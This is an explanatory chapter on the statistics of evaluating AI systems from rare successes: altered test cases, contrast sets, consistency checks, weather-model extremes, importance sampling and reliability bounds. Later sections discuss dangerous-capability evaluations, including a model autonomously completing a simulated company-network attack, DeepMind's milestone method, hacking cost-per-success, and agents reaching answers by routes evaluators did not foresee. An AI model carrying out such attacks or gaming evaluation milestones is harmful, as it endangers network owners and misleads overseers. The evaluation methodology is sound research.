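In the first worked example, the shortcut passed an ordinary test 60% of the time, so one pass raised the probability of competence only from 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose the evaluator alters the case so that the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, while a competent system still passes 90% of the time. A pass now has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, while a failure lowers it to 0.10. Reaching about 0.90 with ordinary cases would take five or six independent passes.

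Altering cases is very useful for rare tasks because an evaluator can make several test cases from one real case. The system's results on these show what its success depended on, but they can't replace results on new patients or new storms.

### One diagnosis and three explanations

Suppose a system reads a patient's file and correctly diagnoses Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. The file comes from a published case report, and it mentions that a doctor referred the patient to a clinic for copper disorders. An evaluator could investigate the success as follows:

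1. List the rival explanations. The system may have combined the symptoms and test results, remembered the case report, or taken the diagnosis from the referral.
2. Change one thing at a time, choosing changes for which the explanations predict different results.
3. Write down the predictions, and what will count as a pass, before running the test.
4. Compare each new answer with the answer to the original case. With many cases, report these paired differences and the result for the worst group, as well as the average.

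The evaluator makes three altered files. One has new names, dates and wording but the same medical facts. Another leaves out the referral. In the last, signs of too much iron replace the signs of too much copper, so the right diagnosis becomes haemochromatosis. The evaluator then writes down how likely the system is to pass under each explanation (the figures are invented):

| Altered file | Combined the evidence | Remembered the report | Used the referral |
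|---|---|---|---|
| New names and wording | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| No referral | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Iron instead of copper | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. If the evaluator tests only the reworded file and the system passes, the probability that it combined the evidence is 0.43, the same as for the referral. If it passes all three files, the probability is about 0.95, assuming the results are independent given the explanation. If it passes the first two but still answers "Wilson's disease" on the third, which points to iron, memory becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.50.

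Changing one detail of a case is hard because other details may depend on it. Copper can leave a visible ring around the iris, for example, so a file with new blood tests and the old eye examination would be inconsistent. A physician would have to check that the altered file makes sense.

Writing down the predictions stops the evaluator from deciding afterwards that an alteration was unfair. It also makes it harder to keep altering the case until the system fails. A competent system with a 90% chance of passing each altered case would have an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20.

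Comparing each original case with its altered version shows which answers changed, which average scores can't. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 original cases right and 80 of the altered versions. Ten answers may have gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, which would suggest that the alteration removed something the system needed. Or 20 may have gone from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, which would suggest that its answers are unstable.

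An average can also hide a group of cases that the system handles very badly. If a model predicts the path correctly for 90% of ordinary storms but only 20% of storms that turn suddenly, and 5% of storms turn suddenly, it is right 86.5% of the time overall. A model that is right for 85% of both groups has a lower average but is much safer for a town that a sudden turn puts in a storm's path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

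### New names and numbers

The best-known altered cases for language models come from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. It is so widely used that models may have seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates in which names and numbers can vary, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Every version of a problem needs the same steps, so a system that knows the method should do about equally well on all of them.

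Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original problems had leaked into training data, and that the models were copying solution steps they had seen rather than reasoning.

The GSM-Symbolic paper calls it striking that scores varied so much between its 50 sets of altered problems, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a system has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems will typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone. So the spread shows only that these models solved some versions of a problem and not others.

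Another test added a detail that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse with such details, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%.

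These results are two years old. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a broader test on the same 100 problems, using seven types of changes at increasing strengths. The stronger models handled most changes in format and wording. Evaluators should not assume that a current model has the weaknesses found in 2024.

### Whether the altered cases were harder

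A lower score on altered cases is evidence that a system used a shortcut only if those cases are no harder than the originals for a system that has the ability. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic contain larger numbers on average than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly.

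Długosz and colleagues re-tested 20 of the models. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between problems, because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the altered versions, and for four of those the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. When the team asked models to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, the size of the numbers no longer mattered. Only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

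This weakens the claim that language models in general could not reason, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, the score of a model that solves 80% of such problems would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the analysis could easily miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points, however many altered versions there were. All the models were also fairly small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

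Later tests can repeat this kind of flaw. *LPDS* (2026) uses the same templates with longer lists of names and objects, but keeps the number ranges that Mirzadeh and colleagues chose. A safer method is to draw new numbers from the same distribution as the originals, or to make some versions easier and others harder and check whether the drop in performance depends on their difficulty.

Comparing AI systems with people can provide a further check, since people also make more mistakes when a question is longer or contains a distraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a student who understood the mathematics would not be expected to vary so much when only the names change. That is plausible, but it is less obvious that such a student would ignore the distracting detail about kiwis, because students learn that every detail in a school problem is usually there for a reason.

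Suppose students' scores fall from 95% to 85% on the altered problems, and a system's fall from 95% to 60%. The students' 10-point drop roughly measures how much harder the problems became, which leaves 25 points of the system's drop to be explained by something particular to the system. If the system had also dropped to 85%, there would be little reason to suspect it of using a shortcut that people don't. But some students rely on shortcuts too, so the comparison works best with people who clearly have the ability being tested.

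### Altered cases that enter training data

Once researchers publish altered cases, developers can train on them, on purpose or by accident. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), a study of training methods, uses a GSM-Symbolic problem generator as one of its tasks. This use is legitimate, but a model trained on thousands of versions of the same 100 templates could master them without getting better at other word problems. Changing the names and numbers would then no longer reveal that the model had learned only the templates.

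Evaluators can generate fresh problems for each test. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a way to change a problem's content while keeping its final answer the same, so nobody has to work out new answers. If the method is used on the original problems, a system that recognises a problem and remembers its answer would still pass. The method can also start from GSM-Symbolic problems, which would reduce this risk because their answers usually differ from the original answers.

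To check one important success, the evaluator can write a few new cases and keep them private. This takes much less work than replacing a whole benchmark, and no system can have been trained on the new cases.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A system that always gives the same answer would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same. Evaluators therefore also need to include small changes that alter the correct answer. Researchers call a group of nearly identical cases with different correct answers a contrast set.

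Mirzadeh and colleagues made problems like this by adding and removing clauses. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, and the problem asks for the price of a 60-minute call:

| Pricing rules | Right answer |
|---|---|
| $0.60 a minute throughout | $36 |
| The price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes (the original problem) | $31 |
| It also drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| In addition, bills over $10 get a 25% discount | $18 |

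A system that has memorized the original problem would answer $31 to all four versions and get only one right. It is therefore more informative to count a group as passed only if the system gets every version right. A competent system that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, would pass the whole group only 41% of the time, so its expected score has to account for this.

All the models did worse as the problems gained clauses, and each extra clause tended to reduce accuracy by more than the last. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as further evidence that the models were not really reasoning. Random slips would not explain the growing losses if each clause added one step, because a system that gets each step right 95% of the time loses slightly less accuracy with every added step. But the researchers acknowledge that a clause may add more than one step. The discount, for example,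 requires a comparison as well as a multiplication.

Sometimes the right response is to say that a question has no answer. If Oliver picks 44 kiwis and eats 60 of them, nobody can say how many are left. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* reports that making questions unanswerable hurt models' performance much more than rewording them did. Performance collapsed on the unanswerable questions, most sharply on those with an impossible premise. An evaluator who only reworded questions would have missed this.

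The backward weather forecasts described earlier are a similar test. A model that followed the atmosphere's real physics should have failed to "predict" the past, so the success that Hassanzadeh and colleagues observed was a warning sign.

### Checking answers against one another

Evaluators often don't know the right answer to a rare, high-stakes question, but they may know how the answers to several questions should be related. For example, if they mirror a chess position and swap the colours, a chess program should rate the new position as good for Black as the original was for White. If the two ratings differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

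Probability forecasts have many such relations. Suppose a system gives a 12% chance that a hurricane will hit a city by the end of September, and an 8% chance that one will hit it by the end of October. These forecasts can't both be right, because any hurricane that hits by the end of September has also hit by the end of October.

Someone could profit from these forecasts without knowing anything about hurricanes. For example, the system could offer to buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if a hurricane hits by a certain date, at prices equal to its stated probabilities. A trader who sells it the September ticket for $0.12 and buys the October ticket for $0.08 gains at least $0.04 from the system whatever happens. If a hurricane hits by the end of September, the two $1 payouts cancel. If the first one hits in October, only the trader's ticket pays, so the trader gains another $1. If none hits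 by the end of October, neither ticket pays.

The Brier score gives the same verdict. Here are the total penalties for the two forecasts, compared with those of someone who says 10% for both dates:

| What happens | Says 12% and 8% | Says 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane by the end of September | 1.6208 | 1.6200 |
| First hurricane in October | 0.8608 | 0.8200 |
| No hurricane | 0.0208 | 0.0200 |

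The consistent forecaster does better whatever the weather, so the evaluator knows before the season ends that the first system's forecasts can be improved. At least one of the first system's probabilities must also be wrong by 2 percentage points or more.

Failing such a check reveals a definite fault, though the system may still have useful information and express it carelessly. Passing is much weaker evidence, because someone who says 10% for both dates every year is consistent but may know nothing about this year's weather. A developer could also average the two numbers automatically, which would remove the inconsistency without improving the system's knowledge of hurricanes. An evaluator using consistency to judge a system should therefore choose relations the developer did not expect, and ask each question in a separate session so that the system can't copy its earlier answer.

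### Leaving strong storms out of training

Researchers with access to a system's training can alter what it has learned instead of altering the test case. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* to test whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any it had seen. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is missing from the record.

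They trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, with different storms left out:

| Training data | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All the data | How well the model does normally |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones anywhere | Whether it can extrapolate from weaker storms |
| The same amount of data, but with all the strong cyclones kept | Whether having less data explains the difference |
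| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Whether it can learn from other oceans |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same, for another ocean |

The researchers trained five copies of each of the five versions from different random starting points. They then tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, starting each model from 51 slightly different initial states. Leaving out the strong cyclones removed a quarter of the training data, and the third version controlled for that loss. It did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

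The version trained without strong cyclones failed to predict how strong Hurricane Lee would become. Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. The pressure at a cyclone's centre falls as it strengthens, and Sun and colleagues counted a pressure below 970 hPa as Category 5. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the first and third versions fell below that level. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and its forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. It predicted a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong. When forecasts began with a cyclone that was already very strong, this version tended to predict that it would weaken towards the strengths in the training data.

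It was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones, so an evaluator would have found the fault only by separately scoring its intensity forecasts for the strongest storms.

The models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better. They forecast that storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the full version. Training on similar storms elsewhere therefore helped, though usually not enough to make up for the missing examples. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but these form differently and did not prepare the model for strong tropical cyclones.

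The experiment also shows a limit of consistency checks. Near the centre of a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure pattern balance each other in a particular way. Neither the full version nor the one without strong cyclones reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The full version was no better at this, although it forecast the storms' strength much better. The check therefore revealed a real fault in both versions but could not have shown which one to trust.

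Sun and colleagues tested one model and one type of weather. They expect other AI models to have the same problem because they learn in a similar way, but retraining takes a lot of computing, about a week on four specialised processors for each copy of FourCastNet. The result doesn't mean that AI models forecast cyclones poorly in general. Chalumeau and colleagues found that two newer AI models had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the whole globe. The findings are compatible because those two models had strong cyclones in their training data.

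### Dubai's record rain

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 mm of rain fell at the airport in 24 hours, as much as normally falls there in a year and a half. In the ERA5 reconstruction, which averages over larger areas, rain around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest amount for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

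Even so, GraphCast and AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Fuxi got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm. This seems to show that two of the models could extrapolate beyond their training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, tested another explanation, that the models had transferred what they learned from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which had produced as much rain or more. They call this transfer translocation.

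Researchers gave GraphCast further training on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, but left the data for Dubai unchanged. They reasoned that if GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai, its forecast should stay the same. Instead, the forecast fell to just above 30 mm. The altered model still predicted the storm's winds and pressure correctly, and its accuracy in 72 other forecasts from 2024 hardly changed, so the training had not simply damaged it.

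This is good evidence that GraphCast used information from other regions, but weaker evidence that it could not extrapolate. Capping the rain in strong storms, rather than leaving those storms out of the data as in the cyclone experiment, adds false examples in which even the right conditions for a deluge produce only 30 mm. A model able to extrapolate might learn that false limit too.

But other results make extrapolation seem unlikely. The five wettest similar storms from 2020 to 2023 produced about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Part of the cause is blurring, which also affected Fuxi's forecasts for Dubai. One day ahead, when its forecasts were less blurred, Fuxi predicted 44 mm.

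*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that a record for one place may be nothing new in a global set of training data. So before taking a success as evidence that a system can handle something new, an evaluator should search all of the training data for similar cases, including those from other places. If there are some, the success is a reason to trust the system on other events with such precedents. GraphCast's success with the Dubai storm, for example, is little evidence of how it would handle a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979.

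### Searching for rare failures by simulation

Altered cases show how a system responds to a change, but not how often such cases occur. If evaluators have a realistic simulator, they can estimate this by making rare conditions common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. The estimated probability of failure is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (1{run i fails} × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ))

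- N is the number of simulated runs, and Σ adds up the results over all of them.
- 1{run i fails} equals 1 if the system fails in run i and 0 if it doesn't.
- xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability of those conditions in real life.
- q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulation.

Conditions that the simulation makes 1,000 times too common therefore count for a thousandth as much.

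Suppose an alarm system depends on three sensors, and each independently breaks on 1% of days. The alarm fails only when all three are broken, but the evaluator doesn't know this. All three are broken on one day in a million, so 800 ordinary simulated days would almost certainly show no failures.

The evaluator instead gives each sensor a 50% chance of being broken. All three will then be broken in about 100 of the 800 runs. Each of these failures gets a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.125, or 0.000008, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000008 ÷ 800, which is one in a million. Its standard error is about 9% of the true value. Ordinary simulation would need about 114 million runs to be as precise.

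The evaluator may make the wrong conditions common. Suppose the alarm also fails when its power supply does, which happens on one day in 100,000, and the evaluator leaves power failures at their normal rate. There is a 99% chance that none of the 800 runs will include one. If none does, the estimate will be about one in a million, when the true figure is about eleven in a million. The method gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but nearly every attempt would make the alarm look much safer than it is.

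Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, encountered a similar problem with heatwaves. They used PlaSim, a physics-based climate model simple enough to run for 50,000 simulated summers, which gave them a reliable answer to compare with. A more economical method starts 400 runs and pauses them at intervals. It copies the runs that seem to be heading for a heatwave and stops others, then gives the remaining runs weights that correct for this. The method's success depends on how it decides which runs are promising:

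| Method | Simulated summers | Result for week-long heatwaves |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim, without copying | 400 | Accurate up to heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years |
| PlaSim, copying runs that are already hot | 400 | Falsely suggested a limit beyond about once in 100 years |
| PlaSim, copying runs that an AI model forecasts will become hot | 400 | Accurate up to about once in 50,000 years |
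| The AI model alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once in ten years |

Current temperature was a poor guide to which runs would become hot, because some severe heatwaves start from ordinary weather. Anyone who selected runs that way might have concluded that hotter weeks were impossible. The AI model was too inaccurate to estimate the probabilities, but its forecasts were good enough to identify the runs more likely to become hot, and PlaSim simulated them. For heatwaves that occur once in 10,000 years, the combination was generally about 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. For the rarest French heatwaves, precision improved only about tenfold.

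These probabilities describe PlaSim's climate, and Lancelin and colleagues note that their study does not address how well PlaSim represents the real climate. The same caution applies to any simulated test of an AI system, because sampling cannot find a failure if the simulator leaves out its cause.

Simulation can also produce a single extreme case. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for and found small changes to the preceding weather that sent the simulated storm west towards the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked for four other hurricanes. An evaluator could use such storms to test whether a forecasting system gives enough warning. But the search looks only for disasters, so it doesn't show how likely they are, and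 the evaluator can check forecasts only against the simulator's output.

### Changing the harness

A system's success may also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. An evaluator can test this by varying the harness while keeping the model and the questions the same.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles with a standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. With a harness that uses its own developer's features for managing what the model keeps in view, it scores 99%. (Both figures are invented.)

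The 39-point difference can't be due to a better model, because the model is the same. The higher score is still legitimate. The score from the standard harness is the right one for comparing the model with a rival, while the higher score is more relevant to someone who will use the model with the developer's features. But neither score alone shows how much of the success is due to the model. To find out, an evaluator could test several models in both harnesses. If a weaker model also rose to nearly 100% with similar features, much of the success would be due to the harness, but if it hardly improved, the result would depend on the combination of model and harness.

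If a system correctly diagnosed a single case of Wilson's disease, a rare condition, using a medical search tool and a long memory, the hospital should rerun the altered cases with the tools it will actually provide. It should rerun them whenever the developer changes the harness, even if the model's name stays the same.

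## How many trials a claim of reliability needs

An evaluator who can repeat a task, even in a simulation, can count how often the system succeeds. A handful of runs, however, is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. The exact confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, shows how wide. For a 95% interval:

- The lower limit is the success rate at which a result this good or better would occur 2.5% of the time.
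- The upper limit is the success rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur 2.5% of the time.

One success in one trial leaves a wide range of possible success rates. The lower limit is 2.5%, because a system with that success rate passes a single trial 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 100%, because a system that never fails would also pass.

Ten runs are better but still leave much uncertain. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer version had done so in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new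 AISI tests*.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the older version in 3 of 10, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the versions were equally good, 9 successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

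Ten runs of each version on the first simulated attack are not enough to show that the newer version is better. It may well be better, since it also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

### Whether it can be done and whether it can be relied on

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something under the conditions of the test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. Three successes in ten trials support that conclusion as firmly as ten in ten would. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

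A claim that people can rely on the system needs much more. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, separates the probability of at least one success in k attempts from the probability of success in all k. For ten independent attempts, the two are very different:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
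|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A 30% success rate could be alarming in a hacking tool, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The same rate could make a diagnostic tool useless, because a hospital that uses it on ten patients needs all ten diagnoses to be correct.

Repeated failure on a task also doesn't establish that an agent can't solve it. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, it will still fail all eight runs 43% of the time, and the exact interval for no successes in eight runs extends up to a success rate of 37%.

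### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system has completed n independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

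This is the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. (The exact two-sided interval would give 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

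An evaluator who plans to allow one failure needs about 4,740 runs, instead of 2,995 with none allowed, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Someone who plans for 2,995 runs, sees a failure, and then decides to continue to 4,740 has given the system two chances to pass, so the true confidence is below 95%.

Tasks that arise naturally but rarely cannot supply this many trials. A hospital that sees one patient with a certain rare disease every three years would need almost 9,000 years to see 2,995 such patients.

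### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Some systems must fail far less often than once in 1,000 trials. Suppose a regulator requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, the developer would have to run the system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years, and the copies might all fail in the same conditions.

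Software engineers have known for decades that demonstrating a very small probability of failure by testing takes very many trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on this point.

A Bayesian calculation makes the same point in another way. Suppose an evaluator begins by considering every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the probability of another n runs without one is

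(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1)

which is just over one half. A thousand clean runs would therefore justify little more than an even bet on the next thousand.

Bayesians reply that evaluators rarely start from such ignorance. They may have a formal proof of part of the system, a simple design, or a long record with similar products. Suppose this evidence gives a 90% probability that the system is sound and fails once in a million runs, and a 10% probability that a fault makes it fail once in 100. A faulty system would complete 300 runs without a failure only 4.9% of the time, so after 300 such runs the probability that the system is sound rises to 99.5%. Testing alone would take about three million runs to support a failure rate of one in a million.

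This is a good reply when the other evidence is good, but the figure of one in a million came from the prior, not the tests. The answer also depends on which faults the evaluator considered. Suppose half of that 10% belongs instead to a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 runs. A system with this fault would complete 300 runs without failing 97% of the time, so the probability of this fault stays at about 5% after the tests. The probability that the system is sound then reaches only about 95%, instead of 99.5%. It is hard to choose a prior for an AI model that developers trained rather than designed step by step.

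### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials often share a condition that makes them succeed or fail together. Ten runs may use the same patient's file, for example, or the same faulty tool.

If every pair of trials has a correlation of r, the variance of the average result is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for n independent trials. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average:

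effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 trials have a correlation of r = 0.2 with one another, their effective sample size is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2), so they are worth about 5 independent trials. More trials of the same kind hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r, which is also 5.

Repeated runs of one task are a common source of correlation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent's probability of success varies from task to task, and that an average pass rate hides how much. An average of 50% could mean that the agent solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

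Real agents can be close to the second pattern. In the main set of runs in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the small coding agent attempted 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times each and failed every attempt on 59% of them. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, ten runs on each of ten tasks count as only about 18 independent trials for estimating how the agent would do on similar tasks. One run on each of 100 tasks would count as 100 if the tasks were otherwise unrelated.

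Repeats still show how reliable the agent is on those ten tasks. The two goals need different calculations, and AISI warns that common analysis methods don't account for this structure and can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

The effective sample size describes how precise an average is, so using it in the rule of three can mislead. Suppose a diagnostic system fails whenever the hospital's network is down, which happens on 2% of days. If an evaluator tests it 3,000 times on one day, there is a 98% chance that it never fails. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 50. The 3,000 tests amount to only one trial for this fault because they all took place on the same day.

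Dependence also matters when engineers test the parts of a system separately. Suppose an alarm fails only if three sensors are all broken, and each sensor passes 1,000 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with each sensor failing once in 1,000 times. If the sensors fail independently, the alarm would then fail once in a billion times. If one power cut breaks all three, the alarm could fail once in 1,000 times. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) found that when failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts of such a system gives no better guarantee than testing the whole.

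### Five passes in a row

Dependence between trials can also make a series of successes worthless as evidence of competence. In the first worked example, a competent system passed 90% of the time and a system using a shortcut passed 60% of the time, so one pass raised the probability of competence from 0.50 to 0.60.

Suppose the system now passes five tests. If the trials are independent, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the probability of competence rises to 0.88.

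But suppose all five X-rays come from one hospital, and the shortcut is a marker that gives the right diagnosis for all five or for none. If the chance that it works is still 60%, a system using it passes all five tests 60% of the time. A competent system, which gets each X-ray right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, passes all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so passing all five tests leaves the probability of competence at about 0.50.

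If a shortcut that works once at a hospital is certain to keep working there, five passes at that hospital are worse evidence of competence than one. A competent system could still make a mistake, so each pass after the first slightly favours the shortcut as the explanation. The evaluator would learn much more from testing the system at five hospitals with different markers.

### Breaking a rare success into milestones

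Sometimes an event is so rare that no practical number of runs would show it. Developers face this problem when they test whether an AI agent could complete a long, dangerous task. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as though it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the rates.

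Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each. It would complete the whole task one time in 400, so there is a 78% chance that 100 full runs would all fail. About 95 of those runs would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. Testing each milestone 100 times gives a much more precise estimate of the overall success rate for roughly the same amount of computation.

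The method assumes the agent must pass every milestone in order. Højmark and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that it underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because of such assumptions. Their longer account, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, describes a test on ten tasks with 100 runs of each milestone and of each full task. The estimates generally matched the true rates when a success counted only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and the true rate lay outside the method's 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks.

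The agents had found other routes. They could sometimes skip a milestone or guess its answer, and one solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone's answer was in kilometres per hour. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, and a more capable agent will probably find more routes that the evaluator didn't foresee.

Even when the milestones are right, the risk depends on how often the agent can try and what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed one of DeepMind's results, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt:

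| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| Goes back to the beginning | 169, or 185 by a more exact calculation |
| Keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone, since the chance of forty straight failures at that rate is 0.912⁴⁰, or 0.025. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, and the probability of that from any given start is about 1 in 16,600. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the probability of getting them within ten attempts is close to 1%.

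A common cause would make both figures too optimistic. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both if it has noticed a certain weakness in the target and fails both if it hasn't. It notices the weakness in 10% of its campaigns. Fresh tests of each milestone would give a pass rate of 10%, and multiplying the two rates would give 1%, but the agent would complete the task 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and testing the milestones separately can't check that assumption.

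### The cost of a success

For an attacker who can keep trying, the price of success may matter more than its frequency. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. A leading model solved one of its challenges in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, so a success cost $224 on average. For another challenge, the success rate was 4.16% at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

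The measure makes a rare success easier to interpret, but it is no more certain than the success rate it is based on. Suppose the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs. The exact interval would run from 0.04% to 8.9%, so the expected cost of the attack could be anywhere from about $43, which almost anybody could afford, to about $9,000.

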